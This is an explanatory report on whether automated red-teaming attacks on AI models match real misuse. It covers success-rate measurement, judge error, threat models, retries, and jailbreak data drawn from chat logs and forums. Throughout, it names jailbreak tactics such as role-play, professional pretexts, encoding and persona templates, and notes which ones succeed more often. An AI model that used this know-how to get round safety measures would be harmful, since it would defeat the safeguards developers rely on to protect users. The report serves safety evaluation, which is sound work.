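# Checking whether automated attacks on AI models match real misuse attempts

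## What automated adversaries are and why their resemblance to real attackers matters

An automated adversary is a program, usually a language model, that writes and sends attack messages to another AI model to see whether that model will do something its developer has prohibited. Developers count how often the attacks work and use that to predict how the model will hold up against people who want to misuse it. The prediction assumes that the program's attacks resemble the ones people make, which may not be true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results on their own poorly predict real-world risk.

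### Safeguards, jailbreaks and success rates

A safeguard is anything a developer puts in place to stop misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by the stage at which they act. During training, developers teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Once the model is in a product, classifiers (programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable) can screen its inputs and outputs. After release, staff can monitor how people use it. Developers combine these safeguards because each misses some dangerous requests that another may catch.

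A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It changes how a person asks, but not what they want. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a standard test of how well models withstand known jailbreaks, distinguishes the hazard, which is the harmful outcome, from the attack, which is the mechanism for bringing it about. In plainer terms, these are the goal and the tactic. Someone whose goal is to get prohibited instructions might ask for them outright, wrap the request in a role-play, or claim a profession that would need them.

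Red teaming means attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses. Red teams usually summarize their results with the attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that a judge counts as producing the prohibited result. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 used this rate. The judge can be a person, but more often it is a classifier, a second language model with scoring instructions, or a script that looks for refusal phrases.

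An attack's measured success rate can vary considerably with the choice of judge. Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same replies from two models, and the success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. Their own human labels gave 4.2 percent for one model and 5.0 percent for the other. The judges disagreed partly because they define harm differently. A script that searches for refusals will count an obviously joking "fake news" story as a success, while a stricter judge treats it as parody.

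Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic of judge error. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose α is 6.25 percent and the judge is right 95 percent of the time in both directions. The measured rate is then about 10.6 percent, and nearly half of the "successes" are mistakes. When attacks rarely work, a small false-alarm rate can swamp the thing that developers want to measure.

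### How the attacking program works

At first people wrote the attacks by hand, through trial and error. That takes skilled staff and a lot of time, and Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, give cost, slowness and lack of scale as the reasons for automating it. By 2022 researchers were using language models to write attacks. In 2023 they introduced programs that optimised strings of characters against a model, and programs in which one language model reworded a request until a second one complied. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, treat all of these as search problems with three parts: a space of possible prompts, a test for success, and a way to get from one prompt to the next.

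OpenAI's GPT-Red, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), is a recent and very large example. It mainly uses prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, though its training also covers jailbreaks. The program receives a goal, such as getting an assistant to leak simulated private data. It drafts a message, saves it as a file and sends it to the model under test, called the defender. It then receives the defender's response and comments from judge models, edits the file and tries again. When an attack seems good enough, or time runs out, GPT-Red submits a final version, which is the only one that counts. During training, GPT-Red is rewarded when that version works and the defenders are rewarded for resisting it, and both improve together.

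Other automated adversaries do not revise their attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, built attacks by combining techniques from a set of 67, which allows more than 100 million combinations. They did not adjust the attacks in response to the models' replies. They call such attacks "static" and use "dynamic" for attacks that adapt to the target.

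Whichever design a developer picks, the search favours attacks that a particular judge scores as successful against a particular defender. It doesn't favour attacks people actually attempt unless the designers add something for that purpose. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues added a filter that rejects attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations. This helps, but it is a weak requirement, because a plausible conversation can still be one that hardly anybody has.

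### Where synthetic and real attempts can differ

The most basic difference between automated and real attacks is in their goals. The MLCommons benchmark uses 24 prompts for each of eleven hazards, which is a sensible way to compare hazards but doesn't reflect how often people pursue each one. The mix of prompts affects the overall score. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that, before any jailbreak, the share of unsafe replies ranged from 1.56 percent for violent crime to 20.31 percent for sexual content. A larger share of sexual content prompts would make the same models look worse. Some test goals are also barely prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "political activities" prompts from a large jailbreak study and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

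Tactics can differ even when the goals match. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collects 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers who were attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers to disguise the text. This is decent evidence of what skilled testers come up with, but very little evidence of how many ordinary abusers of a chat product use ciphers.

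The available comparisons of wording mostly concern ordinary users and the language models that simulate them, so they apply to attackers only by analogy, but the gap they show is large. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 15.3 percent of human messages were short, compared with 1.0 percent of messages from GPT-4o playing the customer, and the simulated customers were uniformly polite. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) covers 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and identifies both human habits absent from the simulators and simulator habits absent from humans. An automated attacker built from similar models could easily differ from real attackers in the same ways.

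Persistence is how long someone keeps trying. Simulated users are less likely than real ones to give up, according to earlier work that *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) builds on. In attacks, persistence raises the measured success rate. If one try succeeds with probability p and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>. At p = 0.01, a single try nearly always fails, but at least one of 50 tries succeeds about 40 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old Meta model, set to give highly random replies. With 50 samples per request, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. They also point out that many published success rates count goals reached after many tries rather than single tries that worked. Such rates are of little use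 for predicting how often people succeed if they give up after two messages.

In direct tests of attacks on four AI models, the attacker's skill made a very large difference for two of them. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that unlock a whole class of blocked tasks. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five dangerous domains. Of 1,000 random combinations of techniques, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations that experts chose from the same pool, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Neither method produced any universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

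Automated attackers also have different tools from human ones. GPT-Red has a terminal, feedback from judge models, and often access to the probabilities that the defender assigned to each piece of text. A person typing into a chat window sees only the reply. But people can also do things that a test on one model leaves out, such as taking a refused request to a competitor's model, which is the behaviour that worries Timm and colleagues.

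Finally, resemblance depends on the product through which the attacker reaches the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that one of their main tests overstates real attackers' success because it leaves out the protections around the model in OpenAI's products. The MLCommons benchmark allows only one message and one reply, so it can't test attacks that escalate over several turns. Srivastava and colleagues note that for a bank's chatbot, a success rate from attacks unrelated to banking may be misleading.

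Missing protections and the ability to keep trying indefinitely raise the synthetic success rate above the real one. Poor choice of tactics lowers it, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

### How the tactic mix changes the answer

The example below uses invented figures to isolate one of these differences. In it, each tactic works equally well whether a person or a program uses it, so only the tactic mix (the share of attempts that use each tactic) varies.

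| Tactic (invented figures) | Share of real attempts | Share of synthetic attempts | Success rate | Points added to real rate | Points added to synthetic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40% | 20% | 4% | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Professional pretext | 25% | 5% | 10% | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradual escalation | 15% | 15% | 12% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Encoding | 5% | 55% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Plain request | 15% | 5% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
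| **Total** | 100% | 100% | | **6.25** | **3.75** |

The overall success rate is each tactic's share of attempts times its success rate, summed over all tactics. That gives 3.75 percent for the synthetic suite and 6.25 percent for the real mix. Over 10,000 real attempts, a developer relying on the suite would expect 375 successes and see 625, with the same model and the same safeguards. The gap comes from how the suite divides its attempts among tactics, not from missing tactics or judging errors. More than half of its attempts use encoding, which almost never works, and only 5 percent use professional pretexts, which work one time in ten. Pretexts alone account for 2 of the 2.5 percentage points between the totals.

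The mix also distorts decisions about what to fix. Suppose the developer blocks every encoded attack. The synthetic rate drops from 3.75 to 3.20 percent, but the real rate only drops from 6.25 to 6.20. Halving the success rate of professional pretexts would lower the real rate to 5 percent, but it would look less effective on the synthetic suite, where the rate would only fall to 3.50. A suite can overestimate the real rate just as easily. One made up entirely of gradual escalation would give 12 percent, almost double the real figure.

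Real tactics do vary this much. In the MLCommons results, role-play and templates drew unsafe replies 35.7 percent of the time and wrappers (requests placed inside a structured format) 32.8 percent. Encoding, direct commands to override the rules, and small alterations to the text each drew them 12.0 to 14.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.08 percent for unmodified requests. The exact rates warrant some caution because the automated judge missed 16.4 percent of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones, and the team had picked the version of each attack that worked best in trials. Maple and colleagues suspect that encoding may score low because some models can't decode the message, in which case its success rate could rise as models become more capable.

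Resemblance matters less when the purpose is to find weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red teaming as an "existence proof", where one working attack shows that a weakness exists, from red teaming as measurement. An attack that no human would ever write still counts as an existence proof. Synthetic attempts need to look like real ones when a developer uses them to measure a percentage and draws conclusions from it.

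If an automated attacker were better than people at every tactic they use, a model that withstood it would withstand them too. But an attacker that was superhuman only at encoding messages would not test how the model responds to people who pretend to be professionals, as 25 percent of the invented attackers do. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers on a set of prompt-injection scenarios, but automated attackers tend to use a narrower range of tactics. Lin and colleagues conclude that automated search scales well but often produces less diverse attacks than people do. In early experiments at OpenAI with a single defender, the attacker often settled into a narrow class of strategies, so the team trained GPT-Red against many defenders. Even so, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

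The shares in the table's "real" column also depend on which attackers are counted. Curious teenagers, fraudsters and a well-funded state team would each produce different shares. The column should describe the attackers that the developer's safety claim covers, which security specialists specify in a threat model.

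## Deciding which attackers a safety claim is about

Before checking its synthetic attacks against real ones, a developer has to write down its safety claim and the quantity the claim is about. "Our model resists misuse" is too vague, because no test result would clearly contradict it. A usable claim might read, to invent an example: "In the three months after release, fewer than 1 in 200 attempts by ordinary account holders to get help with fraud through our chat product will give them something they can use." This specifies the attackers, their goal, the product, the period and what counts as success. It also defines the quantity as a share of attempts, not of people or of prompts in a test set.

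In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six early red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found that broad aims such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. Organisers hoped that a broad brief would produce varied attacks, but testers with little time sometimes kept attacking the same risk area because harmful output was easy to get there. Feffer and colleagues want future organisers to ask, among other things, whether their testers' resources match the adversary's.

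### The probabilistic threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic threat model for jailbreaks, written (s, D, C):

- s, the success criteria, is a rule that takes a request and a reply and returns 1 if the reply counts as prohibited behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. It stands for the correct verdict, which an automated judge can only approximate.
- D, the goal distribution, gives the probability of each harmful request.
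- C, the conditions, covers the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether they can practise on the target model or only on a different one.

These parts determine the attack success probability once the developer also decides how to count repeated tries at the same request. For a single try, it is the probability that s returns 1 when a request drawn at random from D is sent to the model under conditions C. The success rate in a test is only an estimate of this probability.

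Chouldechova and colleagues then set two requirements for comparing success rates. One is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Red-teaming papers often make comparisons that resemble comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. One published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat reported success rates of 89 percent for a new method and 31 percent for an older one. The new method had 392 chances to succeed on each request, while the older one had a single chance. A request that works 1 percent of the time will work at least once in 392 replies about 98 percent of the time, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better.

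Measurement validity means that the test measures the quantity the developer has in mind. This requires the test requests to be a fair sample of D and the judge to agree closely enough with s. Most of the resemblance problem is a problem of measurement validity. If D stands for the requests real people make, a list that a researcher made up to cover a usage policy is probably a bad sample of it, however good the judge is.

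In this framework the tactic comes in as part of the method under test. That suits a comparison of jailbreaking methods, but a claim about real misuse also has to cover who is attacking and which tactics they choose. One way to extend the model is to write the overall success rate as

Σ w(a) × d(g | a) × m(t | a, g) × p(a, g, t),

summed over all kinds of attacker a, goals g and tactics t. Here w is the share of attempts that come from each kind of attacker, d is the share of that attacker's attempts with each goal, m is the tactic mix for that attacker and goal, and p is the chance of success. The table in the previous section is the special case with one kind of attacker and one goal. It's worth keeping the terms apart because totals can hide errors. If fraudsters mostly use professional pretexts and equally numerous teenagers mostly use role-play, a synthetic set that swaps their tactics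 will still have the right overall mix.

Estimating harm requires more than an accurate success rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also includes the number of attackers, how many attacks each one makes per year, and the damage from each success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same factors to nine kinds of cyberattack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them, but neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more. The estimates are tentative, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the attacker who matters is always an amateur.

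### Three claims and the resemblance each needs

Automated attacks need to resemble real misuse attempts most closely when they are used to forecast how often misuse will succeed after release. The forecast is the sum above, so every term has to be close to its real value, and the chance of success has to be for attacks on the actual product, with its classifiers and account bans in place. A developer can at least compare the forecast with production traffic later.

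A claim that one model is safer than another is easier to support than a claim about one model alone, because some errors affect both models equally and cancel out. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues sent each model the same requests with and without the same attacks. They assumed an attacker who can't see inside the system. They measured the "resilience gap", which is the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share under attack. The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points across the eight models. This result describes a fixed set of known attacks, so it holds however often people use each one.

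But readers may use a ranking to judge which model real attackers will find harder to misuse, and then the mix of tactics matters again. In the invented model from the previous section, pretexts work 10 percent of the time and encoding 1 percent. Suppose a rival has rates of 4 percent for pretexts and 5 percent for encoding, and the same rates for everything else. On the synthetic suite, attacks succeed 3.75 percent of the time against the original model and 5.65 percent against the rival, so the original looks safer. With the real tactic mix, the rates are 6.25 percent for the original and 4.95 percent for the rival, so the rival is safer.

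Judge errors can also produce a false ranking of models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed exactly half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, the measured attack success rates are 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other.

The claim that no attacker with a given amount of effort can succeed is about the maximum, not the average. The shares w and m don't affect it, because a tactic that one attacker in 10,000 uses counts as much as the most popular one. The attacker's assumed goals and limits still have to be right. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a related case, in which a hypothetical developer uses skilled testers to put an upper bound on the risk from novices, defined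 as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

Clymer and colleagues' argument requires test requests that are representative of what a novice attacker would ask for, but the testers needn't be representative. They should be more competent than real novices on average, have at least the same resources, and earn a lot for getting past the safeguards. This division is sensible, although testers who are better on average may still be worse at some particular tactic. Representative requests are also hard to choose when there are many routes to the same harm. For those cases, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy or close to harmless uses, reasoning that someone who can't get the model to help with those probably can't get its help with the rest.

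### Typical attackers or the worst ones

Some researchers think automated attacks shouldn't aim to resemble real misuse attempts at all, because attackers adapt. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites repeated cases of defences that held against a fixed set of attacks but broke once attackers optimised against them. Every number the paper reports comes from an adversary who knows the defence.

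*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on a Qwen model succeeded 34.0 percent of the time with no added defence and 9.7 percent with a layered one. Adaptive attacks raised those figures to 74.3 and 45.0 percent. The fixed attacks correctly showed that the layered defence was better, but their 9.7 percent success rate greatly understated the risk from adaptive attackers.

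Learning from the model's replies may not have been the main reason for the jump. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the replies succeeded on 70 with no defence and 41 with the layered defence. The fully adaptive attacker succeeded on 72 and 48. The fixed attacks succeeded on only 33 and 11, so they seem to have been weak.

Rare experts are another reason to look beyond the typical attacker. In FAR.AI's tests, combinations that experts picked were far more likely to be universal jailbreaks than random combinations. Experts' discoveries also spread. Clymer and colleagues note that people who don't intend to misuse a model may find a jailbreak and share it, and novices can then use it. A tactic that is nearly absent from this month's attempts could be common next month, so automated attacks that closely match past attempts can quickly go out of date.

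*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) deliberately tests defences against a weak attacker, who uses prompts already in public circulation and doesn't know which defence is in place. The reasoning is that if a defence fails against off-the-shelf attacks, doing better against cleverer ones wouldn't excuse the failure. That's right, but passing this test is little evidence that a defence would stop a strong attacker.

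A worst-case test still needs a stated attacker. Someone with unlimited tries and a fixed chance above zero on each will eventually succeed, so a test with no limit on tries would give the same result for almost every model. Somebody has to choose the attacker's number of tries, budget, skill and access. Those choices are assumptions about real people, and evidence about real people can show that the assumptions are wrong. FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5, but that result only covers attackers with the testers' methods and patience.

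*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), which concerns prompt injection, reports results for two attackers. The "worst case" attacker has inside knowledge and a reconstructed copy of the system, while the "realistic" one sees only the system's output. The defence held 87 percent of the time against each, compared with 94 percent against fixed attacks. Both 87 percent results have an uncertainty range of 70 to 95 percent, so the test could easily have been too small to detect a real difference between the two attackers. The "realistic" attacker also had a separate language model to judge whether each attempt had worked, which is more help than a person typing into a chat window normally has.

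Stating the safety claim explicitly settles most of the dispute. A developer forecasting ordinary fraud attempts needs to test with typical attackers, because adaptive testing would produce a success rate far above what most users achieve. If a single success could cause the harm, the developer needs to test with a strong attacker that has explicit limits. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that are too conservative "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit.

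### Weighting attempts by harm

Attack success rates normally count every success equally. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 attempts have minor goals, succeed 6 percent of the time and do one unit of harm per success. The other ten have a catastrophic goal, succeed 1 percent of the time and do 100,000 units per success. The overall success rate is almost exactly 6 percent with or without those ten attempts, but they account for about 94 percent of the expected harm.

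Weighting by harm therefore shifts attention to the attackers with the least evidence about them. Ten attempts are too few to show how common each tactic is. If a fifth of these attackers use a tactic, a random sample of ten would miss it about 11 percent of the time. Since nobody could check whether synthetic attackers in the most dangerous domains were typical, there is a practical reason to use strong attackers with explicit limits there.

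In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) use weights that have partly the opposite effect. They multiply the severity of a harm by the probability that the user could carry it out after getting the model's reply. They rate difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), based on expertise, equipment, time and legality. Harmful prompts in two large collections of real chats averaged 1.35 and 1.13, while those in four standard benchmarks averaged about 1.47 times as high. The models they studied were also better at refusing requests that would be hard to carry out than easy ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that benchmarks full of difficult, rare threats can create an "illusion of safety" about common, easy requests.

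That seems right for claims about everyday abuse, but it is less convincing for claims about catastrophic harm. Their scheme scores severity from 1 to 5, so a catastrophe gets only five times the weight of a minor harm. With a steeper scale, the rare threats could dominate again. Maple and colleagues judged by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm when deciding which of their results to publish.

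Because the answer depends so much on the weights, a developer should report them separately from the success rates, so that readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, similarly recommend reporting severity separately from whether the model complied.

### Why retries matter

The previous section's formula for repeated tries holds only if the tries are independent and all have the same chance of success. At 1 percent per try, it gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries. But the average success rate would also be 1 percent if 1 percent of attackers always succeeded and the rest never did. In that case, only 1 percent of attackers would succeed even after 100 tries each. The table adds two cases between these extremes.

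| How the 1% average arises (invented figures) | Succeed within 1 try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attacker has a 1% chance per try | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| Half have a 2% chance, half have none | 1% | 9.1% | 43.4% |
| One in ten has a 10% chance, the rest have none | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one try per attacker can't distinguish these cases. For a given average chance of success, retries help most when every attacker has the same chance, so applying the formula to the average overstates success whenever chances differ. Learning from refusals has the opposite effect, because attackers' later tries are better than their first. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of differing difficulty.

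Experiments show the same thing with requests in place of attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models and varied how random the replies were. The chance of success on a single reply stayed at about 20 percent in most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose with randomness, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 50 plain requests and used a language model to judge the replies. The judge found no successes when Llama answered each request once, but when Llama answered each request 100 times, the judge found at least one success for half of them. An informal check by hand put that share nearer 42 percent.

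Experiments with more tries per request also suggest that some requests are more likely to succeed than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses jailbreak experiments in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of tries. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, it would eventually fall exponentially, which is much faster. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the pattern is a clean power law, but in its model too, the gain from retries depends on how much the chances vary between prompts. A developer therefore can't predict the 100-try success rate from the single-try rate without data on that variation.

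The number of tries allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the open-weight model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that repeatedly reworded requests succeeded 64 percent of the time, while one built on fictional scenarios succeeded 32 percent of the time. The rewording attack had up to 25 replies and the fictional one had a single reply. When they allowed each attack up to five replies, which also meant giving the rewording attack fewer starting points, the rewording attack succeeded 16 percent of the time and the fictional one 66 percent. They recommend plotting success against the number of tries instead of reporting a single figure.

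To turn such a curve into a forecast, a developer also needs to know how long real attackers keep going. Clymer and colleagues measure effort in time and write the yearly risk as

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of misuse efforts per year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. They only count efforts of more than two weeks, so one of theirs could include many conversations. Account bans enter through the time. Testers in the main evaluation keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time, by an amount that a separate team works out by trying to get around the bans.

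## Collecting real attempts from chat logs and jailbreak communities

Once a developer has decided which attackers its safety claim covers, it needs a reference set, a collection of those attackers' real attempts to compare with the synthetic ones. Anyone can build such a set from jailbreak prompts posted online and released logs of chatbot conversations. But the set will only contain attempts that somebody recorded, published and recognised as attacks. If some tactics are more likely than others to meet all three conditions, the set will have the wrong mix of tactics, and collecting more of the same material won't fix it.

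### Prompts that people post

In *Do Anything Now*, the first systematic study of posted jailbreaks, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Of the 15,140 prompts collected, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The researchers mostly relied on the people posting to identify the jailbreaks, for example by tagging a post "Jailbreak". As a check, three people independently labelled 200 prompts of each kind and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

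Shen and colleagues also counted 131 "jailbreak communities", which are groups of similar prompts, not people. They scored each pair of prompts by how few single-character edits would turn one into the other, linked pairs that scored above a threshold, and used an algorithm to divide the network into clusters. About 91 percent of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. This method finds copies and light edits. If two people came up with the same tactic but worded it differently, their prompts would probably land in different clusters, so 131 isn't a count of tactics.

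Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later, so a team that watched only the websites would have seen most of them late. One cluster took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. That delay may have been deliberate, because Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The researchers had found these servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and looking through the 20 largest results. Users of servers that aren't publicly advertised are probably even more secretive.

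Posted prompts are a biased sample of what people try, because people post what they think is worth sharing. They have little reason to post an attack that failed, or a plain request that worked without any trick. Most people who try to get around a refusal probably never post anything. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. About 28 percent said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Since 36 percent of the people screened for the survey were weekly users, that is roughly one UK adult in ten, or several million people. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found 803 accounts that had shared a jailbreak, and 79 percent had done so only once.

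The survey defines jailbreaking broadly, so its results don't show that millions of people seek dangerous help. Entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and wanting particular information were about equally common motives. One respondent said the chatbot had misread a harmless request. But safeguards have to handle these people's attempts in ordinary use, and posted prompts provide very little information about these users.

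Posted prompts are also poor evidence about users' goals. Many are templates that don't include the request the user would add. To test the templates, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 prohibited topics. A reference set built this way combines real tactics with synthetic goals.

### Public chat logs

Chat logs contain whole conversations, including users' goals, failed attempts and plain requests. The two logs that researchers use most come from free websites that didn't require an account.

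*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses, and visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. Part of the site, Chatbot Arena, let people compare two models side by side, so *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

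Nearly half of the conversations were with one open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, which had no dedicated safety training. People have little reason to disguise a request to a model that rarely refuses, so these conversations are better evidence of users' goals than of their tactics. A classifier flagged at least one user message in 3.2 percent of conversations with Vicuna-13B, but in 22.8 percent of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. A few heavy users could account for much of that difference. Zheng and colleagues left duplicates in these counts, and they suspect that scripts submitted some of the near-identical prompts in the dataset. Anyone building a reference set from the log should remove duplicates or cap how much each address contributes.

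For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for their transcripts. Users had to accept a data agreement and then separately confirm that the researchers could publish their conversations. The first release contains about 1.04 million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, collected from April 2023 to May 2024. OpenAI had trained these models to refuse harmful requests, so users had more reason to try jailbreaks than with Vicuna.

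WildChat's users were not typical ChatGPT users. Zhao and colleagues expect the site to have attracted people who work in IT, members of the Reddit forums where users shared the link, and people who wanted anonymity for toxic conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds people in countries that ban ChatGPT and people who wanted to push the model's boundaries. Having more people who push boundaries is partly an advantage for a reference set, because they provide more attempts to study. But anyone planning a serious crime would have a good reason to avoid a site that asks twice for permission to publish their conversations, so the data probably contains too many embarrassing goals and too few dangerous ones.

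WildChat also shows that the number of posts is a poor measure of use. Many of its jailbreaks are exact copies of prompts from the internet. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent. The most frequent, a template for sexual fiction, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. A general persona template appeared less often (2,337 times) but came from more users (531).

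This affects the success rate, because the fiction template drew a flagged reply 62 percent of the time and the persona template only 16 percent. Averaged over all 9,845 uses, the seven templates succeeded about 52 percent of the time. Weighting each template by its number of users instead gives about 44 percent. A developer making a safety claim about attempts needs the average over uses, while a claim about people needs something closer to the average weighted by users.

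### Newer releases

Both logs are old for a field in which tactics change with the models, but more recent ones exist. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an enlarged release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to the end of July 2025. Its open version contains only the non-toxic conversations, which *WildChat 4.8M bucket*, a copy of the dataset's description, puts at 3,199,860 out of 4,743,336. This is a serious drawback here because the missing third would contain most of the recognisable attacks. Researchers have to apply for the complete version, and the maintainers turn down vague requests, according to *WildChat 4.8M Full*.

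Other researchers collect conversations that users have published through share links. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 of these from five chatbots. The dataset *sharetrawl* extends that work and by September 2026 held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms, more than 100,000 of them from 2026. Two language models, a cheap one followed by a stronger one, flagged 6.15 percent as harmful. The rate ranged from 2.3 percent for Perplexity to 10.4 percent for Grok. Share links have the same bias as posted prompts, and the maintainers acknowledge that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous".

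The kind of harm in these collections varies even more than the amount. OpenAI's moderation classifier labeled 88.5 percent of the toxic user messages it found in WildChat as sexual. In *sharetrawl*, 84 percent of flagged conversations involved misinformation and 13 percent sexual content. Some of that difference comes from the users and some from the classifiers. The WildChat breakdown has categories for sexual content, harassment, hate, self-harm and violence but none for fraud or hacking, so a polite request for help with a scam would not fit any of them.

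Data donation, in which people share their chat histories with researchers, avoids relying on the individual conversations people choose to publish. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for exports of their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. A full history could show whether someone came back after a refusal, which isolated conversations can't. But the donors were online gig workers willing to hand over their histories, and people who had used ChatGPT for fraud would be unlikely to volunteer.

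### Finding attacks among ordinary chats

Attacks make up a small share of any log, and a million conversations are too many to read, so researchers first filter them with classifiers. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged any of the user's messages, and as a success if it flagged any of the model's. They warn that the classifier may miss a lot. Zhao and colleagues used two classifiers on WildChat and found that at least one of them flagged 10.46 percent of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73 percent. They looked at messages that only one had flagged and found that most were toxic.

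Toxicity and jailbreaking are different, though, and Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, measured how poorly one serves as a proxy for the other. Four researchers hand-labelled messages that people sent to a Vicuna demo over two weeks in 2023, with a separate label for messages meant to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content using seemingly harmless text. Of 10,166 messages, 7.10 percent were toxic and 1.75 percent were jailbreaks. The team then ran existing toxicity detectors on half of the data.

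| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Flagged messages that were toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 90.9% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 8.1% | 75.9% |
| OpenAI moderation | 10.5% | 84.3% |
| HateBERT | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| Classifier trained on ToxicChat | 83.5% | 75.9% |

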